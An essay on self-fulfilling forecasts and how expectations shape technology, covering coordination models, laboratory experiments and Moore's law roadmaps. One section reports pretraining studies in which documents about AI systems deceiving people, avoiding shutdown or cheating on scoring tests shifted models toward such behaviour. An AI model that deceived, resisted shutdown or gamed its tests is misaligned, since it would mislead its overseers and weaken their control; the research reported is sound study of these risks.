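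If workers moved to whichever industry paid more today, an economy would end up entirely in the new industry if it began above the break-even share, and entirely in the old one if it began below. Krugman objected that if people move only gradually, moving must be costly, and someone who bears that cost will care about future wages as well as today's. Future wages depend on how many others move, and those others are making the same calculation. If moving cost nothing, however, the starting point would be irrelevant, and everyone would go at once to wherever they expected everyone else to go.

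Three quantities determine which account is right:

- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less people value income that comes later.
- β measures how much workers gain when others move too. Pay in the new industry is 1 + β × (the share of workers there, minus the break-even share).
- γ measures how easy it is to move. It is the share of the workforce that moves in a year when moving is worth one year's pay in the old industry.

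The value of moving is the sum of all future differences in pay, discounted at the rate r, and workers move at a speed equal to γ times that value. These two relations form a pair of differential equations. If r² is at least 4βγ, each starting point leads to only one outcome, so history determines where the economy ends up. If r² is less than 4βγ, there is a range of starting points around the break-even share from which the economy can go either way, depending on what workers expect. Outside that range, history still determines the outcome.

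Suppose r is 10% a year, β is 1 and γ is 0.01, meaning that 1% of the workforce moves in a year when moving is worth a year's pay. Then r² is 0.01 and 4βγ is 0.04, so expectations can determine the outcome. They no longer can if r doubles to 20%, which raises r² to 0.04, or if β or γ falls to a quarter of its value, which lowers 4βγ to 0.01.

Impatient people care little about what others will do later. When β is small, what others do hardly matters, now or later. If moving is slow, pay will stay near today's level for years whatever anyone expects, so people sensibly base their choice on today's pay.

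Within the range where expectations decide the outcome, the model allows workers to move back and forth between industries just because everyone expects everyone else to. It also allows them to stay in an industry that pays less, waiting for some unpredictable day when others will start to join them, though Krugman considered most such stories silly.

The model is about where workers end up, but the same reasoning applies to firms deciding whether to back a new technology. A shared forecast should have more influence where firms benefit greatly from each other's investments, as when a chip manufacturer needs a toolmaker to be ready on time. It should have less where investors want their money back quickly. For an investor who discounts the future at 30% a year, r² is 0.09, more than twice the 4βγ in the example. A forecast should also be unlikely to change established industries that are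 far from the break-even point.

### How private information can leave one outcome

In these models, beliefs can determine which outcome occurs partly because everyone knows the facts exactly and knows that everyone else does. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, argued that economists had adopted such assumptions to keep the mathematics simple, and that much of the apparent power of belief came from these assumptions. In a global game, each player instead has slightly different private information.

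Their main example comes from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a project. If both invest, each gains θ, in billions of dollars. A firm that invests alone gains θ - 1, and a firm that stays out gains nothing. If θ is above 1, investing pays whatever the other firm does. If θ is below 0, it never pays. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two self-consistent outcomes: both firms invest, or neither does.

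Now suppose neither firm knows θ exactly. Each has its own estimate, with a small random error, and knows only that the other's estimate is probably close. A firm with an estimate below 0 will stay out. If a firm's estimate is just above 0, there is about an even chance that the other firm's estimate is lower, and so below 0, in which case the other firm will stay out. Investing would therefore lose about half a billion dollars on average, so this firm stays out too. A firm with a slightly higher estimate then also has reason to stay out, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates.

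The same reasoning works downwards from 1. A firm with an estimate just below 1 thinks there is at least a roughly even chance that the other will invest, so it expects to gain about half a billion and invests. The two chains of reasoning meet at one half, so each firm invests if its estimate is above one half and stays out if it is below. Any other behaviour is ruled out. This holds however small the errors are, so even a tiny amount of private uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome for any given pair of estimates.

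In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved the general result for games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink toward zero, players must choose the "risk-dominant" action, which in this example is the one that pays better if the other firm is equally likely to invest or stay out. Morris and Shin obtained the same cutoff of one half for a large number of firms. Managers can make the same choices without following the whole chain of reasoning if they treat every possible share of other firms investing, from none to all, as equally likely.

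This is a serious objection to the idea that belief can determine a technology's future. If θ is 0.4, both firms would gain $400 million by investing together, but neither invests, and optimism cannot become self-fulfilling. Each firm's fear about what the other will do can still prevent a profitable project, but θ, which depends on costs and demand, determines whether it does.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and actions, and again found a single outcome as the errors shrink to zero. But that outcome may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed, and in those cases the physics and costs alone still don't determine what happens.

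### What a public announcement adds

The two firms in the example have only private information, whereas everybody can read a published forecast, and everybody knows that the others can read it. Morris and Shin added a public estimate of θ to the game. Call its typical error τ, and the typical error of each firm's private estimate σ. They found that there is only one outcome for every value of the public estimate if

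(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

If the left side is greater than 2π (about 6.3), more than one outcome is possible for some public estimates. Suppose the public estimate has a typical error of $200 million (τ = 0.2) and the private ones $100 million (σ = 0.1). The left side is then about 3.5, and the outcome is unique. If the private errors also rise to $200 million, the left side is about 17, and people's beliefs can determine which outcome occurs for some public estimates. But if both errors rise to $400 million, the left side falls to about 4.2, and the outcome is unique again. A public forecast that everyone knows to be very inaccurate is therefore a poor way to coordinate.

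A public estimate can have a large effect even when the outcome is unique. If the public estimate has an error of $200 million and each firm's private estimate has an error of $100 million, each firm's best estimate of θ gives the public estimate a weight of 20%. By Morris and Shin's equation, a firm then needs a best estimate of about 0.82 to invest if the public estimate is one third, but only about 0.18 if it is two thirds.

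A firm whose best estimate is 0.6 in both cases stays out after the pessimistic public forecast and invests after the optimistic one. Its decision changes only because of what it infers about the other firm from the public forecast. Morris and Shin call this effect the publicity multiplier. It makes a published forecast more influential than a private briefing with the same content.

Some indirect evidence suggests that firms pay for this kind of publicity. Morris and Shin describe a study by Michael Chwe of television advertising during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Advertisers pay an unusually high price per viewer for it. Chwe guessed in advance which products people want more if others have them too, such as computers and beer, and which they don't, such as batteries. He found that sellers of the first kind were the ones who paid extra for large audiences.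 This shows that advertisers value an audience whose members know that others are watching, but not how much the advertisements changed what people bought.

Public information can also come from sources other than a forecaster. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning let players trade a financial asset before deciding what to do. Everyone can see the asset's price, which reveals some of what the players privately know, and the price becomes more informative as their private information improves. When the errors are small enough, more than one outcome is always possible again, which reverses the original result. The same happens if players can imperfectly observe what others are doing. Firms considering a new technology usually can, since they see their competitors' share prices and announcements of new factories.

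*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) listed this among recent criticisms of the global games approach, along with the problem that economists may not know what the noisy signals are in real life. Unless they know that, it is hard to tell whether a particular industry has one possible future or several. The objection from global games refutes the simple claim that any outcome worth pursuing together will happen if everyone believes in it, but it leaves plenty of room for public forecasts to matter.

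### Accurate forecasts and influential ones

Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect what they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in a 2020 paper of that title. For example, a bank's software might predict that a borrower will default, and the bank might then charge a higher interest rate that makes default more likely. A prediction is stable if it remains the best one for the outcomes it leads to. But a different prediction could lead to different outcomes and have a lower error on those.

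Suppose the chance that a machine arrives by 2045 is 36% plus 0.4 times the chance people believe it has. If people believe 60%, the chance is 36% + 0.4 × 60% = 60%, so 60% is the fixed point. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the machine arrives, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who publishes 60% can expect a score of 0.24.

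If she publishes 80% instead, the true chance rises to 68%. Her forecast is now 12 points too high, but her expected score improves to 0.232, the best she can get, because the machine's arrival is less uncertain and this helps her score more than the exaggeration hurts it. Since her forecast influences the outcome, a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty rewards her for exaggerating.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point more generally. One reader suggested that it might explain why people are overconfident. If confidence makes success more likely, as William James thought it did for his climber, then the most useful level of confidence is more extreme than the actual chance of success.

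In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an AI system whose forecasts can influence the world. Stop-gradients adjust each prediction as though the outcome were already fixed, so the system isn't rewarded for changing the world to match its forecast. A forecaster who used this method after publishing 80% would revise to 68%, then to about 63%, and eventually settle at 60%.

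None of these forecasts leads to the best outcome for everyone else. People who want the machine would prefer the public to be certain it will be built, which would raise the chance to 76%, while those who fear it would prefer the public to think it impossible, which would lower the chance to 36%. Both forecasts would be false, and they would work only while the public trusted the forecaster.

### The size of the slope

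Theory can show when belief has a strong effect, but it can't give the slope for any real technology. The 0.4 and the values of r, β and γ in these examples are invented. To estimate a real slope, a researcher would have to apply Biggs's test and compare what happens under at least two different beliefs.

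## Experiments that plant a prediction

An experimenter can compare the effects of two beliefs by randomly assigning people to one or the other. If a teacher expects a lot of a child because a researcher drew that child's name from a hat, nothing about the child can explain the expectation. This removes the main difficulty with historical cases, where an underlying trend can produce both the belief and the outcome.

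The experiments are about schoolchildren, errands, pop songs, artificial markets and small language models. Nobody has planted a false arrival date for a technology and tracked the effects for thirty years. In most of the experiments, the closest measure to a response slope is how much an outcome changes when people's expectation of it changes.

### Teachers and pupils

The most famous of these experiments is in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson. They gave pupils at a Californian elementary school an unfamiliar intelligence test and told the teachers that it could identify children who were about to improve quickly. They then gave the teachers a list of names, which they had picked at random. By the end of the school year, the 65 named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the 255 others had gained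 8.4.

Almost all of this difference came from the two youngest grades, which contained only 19 of the named children. The seven in first grade gained an average of 27 points, against 12 for their classmates. Across the four older grades, the named children gained about one point more than the rest. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike also objected that the test was unsuitable for young children. One first-grade class had an average reasoning score equivalent to an IQ of 31, absurdly low for ordinary pupils.

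Stephen Raudenbush pooled 18 experiments of this type in 1984 and found an average effect on IQ of about 0.11 standard deviations, or less than two points. The effect was larger when teachers received the false information before meeting the pupils or soon afterwards. The information had almost no effect when teachers had already known the pupils for more than two weeks.

Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005). They concluded that the effects are real but usually small. When a teacher's expectation rises by one standard deviation, the pupil's achievement typically rises by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The effects seemed more likely to fade over the years than to build up, though they may be much stronger for pupils from stigmatized groups. Teachers' expectations predicted achievement mainly because they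 were accurate.

A slope of 0.1 to 0.2 is about the best-supported number in this literature, but much of the evidence for it comes from studies that measured teachers' own expectations and adjusted for pupils' earlier results. Those studies can't fully rule out that teachers noticed something real about their pupils that the adjustment missed. If they did, the true slope is lower.

### Predicting one's own work

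People usually finish projects later than they predict. In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) tested whether an optimistic prediction still makes people finish sooner than they otherwise would. In four experiments, they led some participants to predict an early finish and others a late one by using anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting value pulls people's estimates towards it. They then recorded when participants started or finished the work.

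Participants who were led to predict an early finish did finish earlier if they could do the task in a single sitting. If the task needed several sessions, the planted prediction did not affect when they finished. Buehler and colleagues concluded that a prediction helps people get started, but that its influence fades over a long project with many stages.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the slope for a date. Its result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an optimistic date will speed up a technology, because developing a new kind of machine takes thousands of working sessions. But the participants were predicting their own work and nobody else was relying on the prediction, whereas a company that has told its suppliers when to deliver will find it harder to forget the date.

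Predictions about one's own good deeds have produced much larger effects. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree, if someone called, to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. About 49% said they would, and 31% agreed when they were later called. Among people who had not been asked for a prediction, only 4% agreed. People greatly overestimated their willingness to help, but making the prediction closed more than half the gap between the 49% who said they would agree and the 4% who agreed without predicting.

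Sherman varied whether people made a prediction, not what they predicted, so the result may have little to do with expectation. People who had told a stranger that they would help may have felt that they had more or less promised to, which would have made the prediction a goal.

Later studies have found a smaller effect. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that asking people whether they expected to vote raised turnout. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated this in 2003 with a far larger sample and found no effect. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues combined 116 tests of such questions and found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

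If the promise is what matters, an explicit target should work at least as well, and targets have been studied extensively. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed goal-setting theory, reported in 2002 that people given a specific, difficult goal outperform people told to do their best by about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. One of their examples was a 1975 study by Latham and James Baldes of American logging crews, who had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After the researchers set a goal of 94%, the crews reached about 90% and stayed near that level for months. The study had no comparison group working under the old instruction, so other changes could have contributed, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

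The crews had plenty of slack and already knew how to load a truck, which makes their work different from research. Robert Wood, Anthony Mento and Locke (1987) compared 125 goal-setting studies and found an effect of 0.76 standard deviations on the simplest tasks, such as reacting quickly to a light, and 0.42 on the most complex, which included scientific and engineering work. The smaller effect is still substantial and is larger than most of those from planted expectations. This fits the distinction between accepting a forecast and adopting a goal, although these studies didn't test the two against each other on the same task.

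Hard targets can also change what people build. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto, which Ford's management wanted on sale by 1970 at under 2,000 pounds and under $2,000. Ford met the targets partly by skipping safety checks, and the car's fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. This is a single case, not an experiment, but it shows that people can meet a deadline by sacrificing something the target left out.

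Goals and promises concern a person's own conduct, but an investor who reads a forecast has to decide how much to risk on events she can't control. Petropoulos Petalas, van Schie and Hendriks Vettehen (2017), in *Forecasted economic change and the self-fulfilling prophecy in economic decision-making*, put forty people in a similar position. In each of 180 rounds, participants pumped up a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the round's money if it burst. Between rounds, they read short messages saying that the odds might soon improve or worsen.

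The messages changed how far people inflated the balloons and how much they earned, and the effects lasted, even though the odds never systematically changed. The researchers called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't meet the definition used for technology, because the forecast was about the odds and stayed false. They showed that a baseless forecast can change how much risk people take, which is only the first of the two links between a belief and an outcome.

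### A music chart turned upside down

In the experiments described so far, each person's belief mostly affected their own behaviour or one pupil's results. When people can see each other's choices, a false belief can also spread to other people.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this with 12,207 visitors to a website where they could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site showed how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once a real ranking had emerged, the researchers inverted it for some later visitors, giving the least popular song the download count of the most popular, the second least popular the count of the second most popular, and so on. They then let the counts grow naturally.

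For most songs, the false ranking became true. Songs that had been moved up kept attracting downloads, while those moved down stayed neglected. But the very best songs climbed back up over time, so the inverted ranking as a whole did not sustain itself. People also downloaded fewer songs in total when the ranking was false.

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had found a similar pattern without deceiving anyone, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They split 14,341 participants between a version of the site that hid other people's choices and several separate versions that showed them. Seeing other people's choices made hits bigger and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

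A reanalysis by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, helps explain why quality still counted. They separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it, and found that other people's choices affected only the first. A false ranking changed which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

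Good songs can recover because some people will choose the best song even if many others choose whatever is popular. Each of these choices makes the better song look slightly more popular, which gives the next person more reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt describes this process in *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*.

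Something similar could happen to competing designs for a machine. A forecast that one design will win could bring it the first customers and engineers, and if the designs are about equally good, that early support may be enough to make it win. If one design is much better, and people can try it without spending much time or money, a false forecast that a rival will win will probably only delay its success. But technology is often slow and expensive to test. A listener can judge an unpopular song in a few minutes, while a company may need ten years and several billion dollars to find out whether an unpopular reactor works.

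The songs also existed before anyone ranked them, so we can learn from the experiment which of several available things people adopt, but we can learn little from it about how soon somebody will invent a new one.

### Markets with a built-in slope

In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants only predict a price, and a computer then calculates the actual price from their predictions. The researchers pay them for accuracy. Because the researchers write the rule for this calculation, they know the response slope exactly and can observe how people form beliefs under it.

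Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two such rules. One imitated a market for a crop, where farmers who expect a high price grow more and so drive the price down. The other imitated a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy and so drive it up. In a 2004 report on the work, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, they described 78 participants divided into 13 markets of six. Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, gives the two rules, to which the computer added a small random error:

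- Crop market: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)
- Share market: price = 20/21 × (3 + average forecast)

The slopes are about −0.95 and +0.95. In both markets, the fixed point is 60, which economists call the fundamental price.

Prices in the crop markets quickly settled at the fundamental price, while those in the share markets tended to swing widely and stay away from it for long periods. The size of the slope was the same in both, so it can't explain the contrast. If everybody predicted the last price they had seen, any deviation from 60 would shrink by about 5% a round in either market. The two rules differed in how they rewarded mistakes, as the following calculation (which ignores the random error) illustrates.

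| | Crop market | Share market |
|---|---|---|
| Price if all six forecast 70 | 50.5 | 69.5 |
| Each forecaster's error | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| Price if five forecast 70 and one forecasts 60 | 52.1 | 67.9 |
| Error of the five who forecast 70 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| Error of the one who forecast 60 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

If a group in the crop market wrongly agrees on a price of 70, its members find out at once, and anyone who keeps predicting the fundamental price earns more than they do. When a group makes the same mistake in the share market, its predictions look almost perfectly accurate. A member who knows the fundamental price and predicts it earns less than the others, and would earn more by predicting 70 too.

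If a technology had a slope near one, its forecasters would be in the same position. Experts who all expected a machine ten years later than its true potential allowed would see it arrive only about half a year before their date, and they would take this as proof of their good judgement. Anyone who had worked out the true potential would have a bad record, because the machine would arrive years after the date they gave.

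A gentler slope makes the error much easier to see. With a slope of two thirds and the same fixed point, a group that agrees on 70 gets a price of 66.7, an error that people paid for accuracy will notice. Joep Sonnemans and Jan Tuinstra (2010) compared strong feedback with a slope of about that size and found that prices converged quickly under the weaker feedback. When other economists ran share-type markets for many more rounds, prices eventually tended towards the fundamental value even with strong feedback.

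The researchers chose the slope in these experiments, so the results don't measure the slope in any real industry. The formal theory doesn't settle whether people will find a fixed point when one exists, and the experiments show that they won't necessarily do so.

### Announcements with nothing behind them

The crop and share markets each had only one fixed point. Where there are two, a public forecast with no information in it could, in theory, determine which one people reach. Economists call such an irrelevant signal a sunspot.

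In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) built a market in which goods were worth more to traders if the market price was high, so either a high or a low price could sustain itself. Before trading, they announced at random that the forecast was high or low. In one version, traders submitted sealed bids and offers and the market set a single price, which always came to follow the announcement. In the other, traders could see each other's bids and offers as they arrived, and the announcement affected the price only occasionally.

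Duffy and Fisher attributed the difference to the flow of information. A trader who must bid without seeing the other bids has little to rely on except the announcement. A trader who can watch the bids come in can respond to those instead. The announcements also worked only if traders shared an understanding of what they meant, so a word with no obvious connection to prices wouldn't work.

An industry deciding whether to build a new kind of machine is somewhere between these two markets. Companies keep their research secret and commit money years in advance, which resembles the sealed bids, but they can also see each other's factories going up.

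*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2019) used a setting closer to investment. Participants ran firms that were more productive when other firms employed more people, much as Krugman's workers earned more when others joined them in the new industry. The experiment had a good steady state, in which every firm employed many people, and a bad one, in which every firm employed few. Some groups learned to switch between high and low employment by following irrelevant announcements, although everyone would have earned more by staying at the high level. Other groups appeared to settle at one level.

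Economists have also staged small bank runs in which random public announcements predicted how many depositors would withdraw. The announcements strongly affected behaviour only when it was unclear whether waiting was safe. People largely ignored them when waiting paid off even if many others withdrew, or when it paid off only if almost nobody withdrew. Correia and colleagues found much the same with real banks, where runs mostly ruined those that were already weak.

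These results partly answer the objection from global games that small private doubts leave only one possible outcome, because people in laboratories do follow meaningless public signals. But the experimenters designed each game to have more than one self-consistent outcome, and a real industry may have only one.

### Predictions that no human has to believe

Large language models have created a new way for written predictions to influence what happens. A model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on it might behave the same way.

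Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In one model's artificial documents, AI systems facing a high-stakes choice did what their developers would want, while in the other's they did something misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

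The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 described situations that the researchers had kept out of the documents, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| Text the model learned from | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
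|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of misaligned AI make models behave worse is weaker than the evidence that stories of well-behaved AI make them behave better. Adding stories of misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Each question had two options, so random answers would score 50%, and the rise may mean only that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned action. When the researchers removed discussion of AI, the rate fell by 14 to 18 points, which is better evidence that gloomy text does harm. Adding stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than adding stories of misaligned AI, and the effect spread to new situations.

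After pretraining, companies train models further to be helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same additional training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model pretrained on text about aligned AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model pretrained on extra stories of misaligned AI also behaved better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. In other versions, where they added the stories only late in pretraining, the harm persisted.

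Because pretraining is expensive, they could train each version only once, and some of the differences could be accidents of a particular run. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. However, a different group had found an effect in the same direction. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on documents that discussed AI systems cheating on the tests used to score them. The documents contained no examples of how to cheat, but training on them changed how often the models cheated. Further training removed the most serious cases.

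Merton's account requires somebody to believe the false definition of the situation, but in these experiments nobody has to. Some of the documents were fiction, and they would have had the same effect if every human reader had thought them ridiculous. The documents affect the form of the technology, meaning how the systems behave, rather than when it is built, except perhaps indirectly if bad behaviour leads companies to delay a release.

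### From the laboratory to a technology that takes decades

Most of these experiments test how belief affects action. The slope for a real technology also depends on how much sooner the technology arrives when people try harder, and that effect can be small. Suppose a machine is 20 years away, and ten of those years are for durability tests and other steps that more money can't speed up. People then start to expect the machine ten years earlier than they did before, and they put in 20% more effort. The other ten years of work now take about 8.3, so the machine arrives about 1.7 years sooner, and the slope is 1.7 divided by 10, or about 0.17. A laboratory experiment might show whether the 20% is plausible, but it can't test the ten years that depend on physics.

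Raudenbush's two-week finding seems likely to apply to technology forecasts too. Teachers who already knew their pupils ignored the planted forecasts, and an engineer who has spent her career on batteries will probably ignore a stranger's forecast about next year's batteries. But nobody has experience with the machines of 2045, so people would be least likely to resist a planted belief about technology that far off. Researchers have barely studied how experts respond to such distant forecasts, although some surveys have shown members of the public different dates for advanced AI.

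In the laboratory, planted beliefs tended to weaken as evidence came in. The best songs recovered, prices drifted back to the fundamental value in long experiments, and the effects of teachers' expectations faded. If beliefs about technology follow the same pattern, a false one should matter less over thirty years than over three. But participants in the price experiments learned the true price every round, while people who believe a forecast for 2045 may get no clear correction until then.

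Investment in technology also has effects that outlast the belief behind it, whereas a song that loses its false popularity just stops getting downloads. If investors build a factory because of a forecast and later stop believing it, the factory and the people who learned to run it remain. Early mistaken optimism could therefore bring a technology forward permanently, an effect that none of these experiments was designed to detect. Such optimism could also leave investors unwilling to try again for twenty years.

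The contrast Buehler and colleagues drew between short and long tasks seems to be the most useful finding for an industry. Nobody can build a machine in one sitting, but managers can divide the work into steps, each due in a year or two and with somebody waiting for it. If a distant forecast speeds up a technology at all, it probably does so mostly through these nearer deadlines.

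## How Moore's law became a target

Chip makers have worked to nearby deadlines of this kind for decades. They plan around "generations", each a new set of tools and materials for making smaller components, and for most of that time they have expected a new one every two or three years. Moore's law, which began as one man's extrapolation from a few data points, became the basis of that schedule.

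### Moore's two predictions

In 1964, executives of leading chip companies made forecasts at a conference in New York. As Moore recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), one of them expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates (simple switching circuits) a year in about ten years. Another thought 250,000 gates would fit on a single wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips, and a third thought a finished wafer would cost $10. Nobody could have planned a factory around these forecasts, because together they implied that the industry's annual output would need only 3,000 wafers and cost $30,000 to make.

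Moore made his own forecast the next year, when *Electronics* magazine asked him to look ten years ahead. Chips that combined several components still cost more than the same circuits wired from separate parts, and the military bought most of the chips. Moore wanted to persuade readers that chips would become the cheaper option, and he had a commercial interest in doing so because his employer, Fairchild, sold them.

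Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until the chip becomes so complicated that too many copies come out faulty. Moore found that the number of components at which each was cheapest had doubled every year, from a single transistor in 1959 to about 60 on a chip that Fairchild was about to release. He projected the same growth for ten more years, to about 60,000 components. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, points out that Moore thought manufacturers could reach this number by making chips larger, without shrinking the components. Engineers later came to treat shrinking as the central part of Moore's law.

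Until 1975, the most complex chips stayed close to the predicted line. In a talk that year, Moore divided the roughly 65,000-fold increase into a factor of 32 from smaller components, 20 from larger chips and about 100 from better use of the space. He expected the gains from using space better to run out, because Intel was developing memory chips that had almost no unused space. He predicted that the number of components would keep doubling every year for about five years, and then every two years. But radiation from the packaging corrupted the data in those memory chips, Intel dropped them, and the slowdown began at once instead of five years later.

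Neither prediction seems to have been a target at first. Moore said in a 2005 interview that he didn't think anybody had planned their business around the one from 1975. In the 1975 talk, he also expected wafers to keep growing at the same rate. A colleague later pointed out that this would have meant wafers 57 inches across by 2000, whereas the largest in use are about 12 inches. Moore made both extrapolations by much the same method, so his authority can't explain why one held up fairly well and the other became a joke at Intel.

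### From Intel's laboratory to an industry roadmap

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, did much to spread the idea early on. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) reports that Mead took Moore's latest graphs to universities, electronics companies and the military. He also showed that transistors would work better as they shrank, when most people assumed the opposite. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) quotes Mead as saying that Moore gave people "permission to believe" that progress would continue. Mead's calculations supported this belief, so it was better founded than the rumour about Merton's bank.

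The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving research at Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and beating their competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his closest colleagues promoted the law to the rest of the industry. This doesn't quite match Moore's recollection of 1975, though Moore may have been modest, or thinking of other companies.

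In Moore's account, companies did not analyse their pace at first, but gradually noticed that a new generation arrived about every three years. They then deliberately tried to continue the pattern, so a forecast based on their past work became a goal.

Foreign competition gave American companies a reason to pursue this goal together. Japanese companies released 64-kilobit memory chips almost two years before most of their American rivals, and by the mid-1980s Japan had overtaken the United States in semiconductor market share. In 1987, American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium with an annual budget of $200 million, half of it paid by the Defense Department. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group, prepared the first national roadmap in 1992 and issued new editions in 1994 and 1997. As Kyu describes in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, the Association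 invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join in 1998. A full international edition then appeared every two years until 2015.

### Why a published date might hold

Each roadmap contained dates for future generations of chips. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the year when companies would first ship memory chips with features 180 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide. Eight groups of experts, each responsible for an area such as lithography (printing patterns onto silicon with light), then worked backwards from the date to list what the tools and materials would have to achieve by then. In the tables, white meant that manufacturers had a working solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of one. Engineers called the red entries the "red brick wall".

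The dates ran fifteen years ahead, far enough that usually no one would yet know how to meet the last ones. Companies would pay to perfect the tools for the nearest generations, share the cost of studying alternatives for later ones, and leave the most distant problems mainly to universities and government laboratories.

A toolmaker could learn from a roadmap when its customers would want a new machine, and that the makers of other equipment for the same generation were aiming for the same date. A factory can't use a new printing machine without matching chemicals and masks, so the toolmaker had a better reason to invest if it expected all of these to be ready together.

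Chip makers had to worry about being late with a new generation of chips. Moore compared their business to selling land, because the price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in the industry. A company that fits fewer components onto each acre pays more per component. It also misses the newest products, which are usually the most profitable. So each company orders new machines when it expects its competitors to. If the generation arrives on time, everybody has more reason to believe the next date and plan around it.

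The roadmaps did not commit anyone to anything. Kyu notes that they did not specify who would fund which research, and that their editors avoided recommending particular solutions. They were closer to forecasts that also listed what was still missing, and each company decided whether to adopt the dates as goals.

In 2001, for example, nobody knew how to make memory cells (the parts of a chip that each store one bit) as small as the roadmap required for 2013. By 2007 researchers had a solution that used a radically different transistor, and by 2013 it was ready for mass production. Kyu credits the early warning with getting the research started soon enough. That is plausible, but the largest memory makers would probably have seen the problem coming even without the roadmap, and they could hardly have ignored it.

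### A game with two schedules

Suppose two chip makers must each choose whether to release a new generation of chips every two years or every three. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | Firm B chooses two years | Firm B chooses three years |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A chooses two years | 3, 3 | −1, 0 |
| Firm A chooses three years | 0, −1 | 2, 2 |

If both firms choose two years, neither wants to change, because a firm that slowed down alone would earn nothing instead of $3 billion. The same is true if both choose three years. A firm that sped up alone would lose $1 billion instead of earning $2 billion, perhaps because it would have to pay the whole cost of developing new tools instead of sharing it with the other firm. Both schedules are therefore equilibria. The firms would prefer the faster one, but they could stay on the slower one indefinitely.

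Each firm's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to choose two years. If that chance is p, a firm earns 4p − 1 on average from a two-year cycle and 2 − 2p from a three-year cycle. These are equal when p is one half, so a published roadmap with a two-year cycle can move both firms to the faster schedule if each thinks the other is more likely than not to follow it. With these numbers, private doubts of the kind Morris and Shin studied don't push the firms toward either schedule, so even a slightly credible date could determine which one they choose. If going ahead alone cost $2 billion, each firm would have to be more than 57% sure that the other would follow the roadmap.

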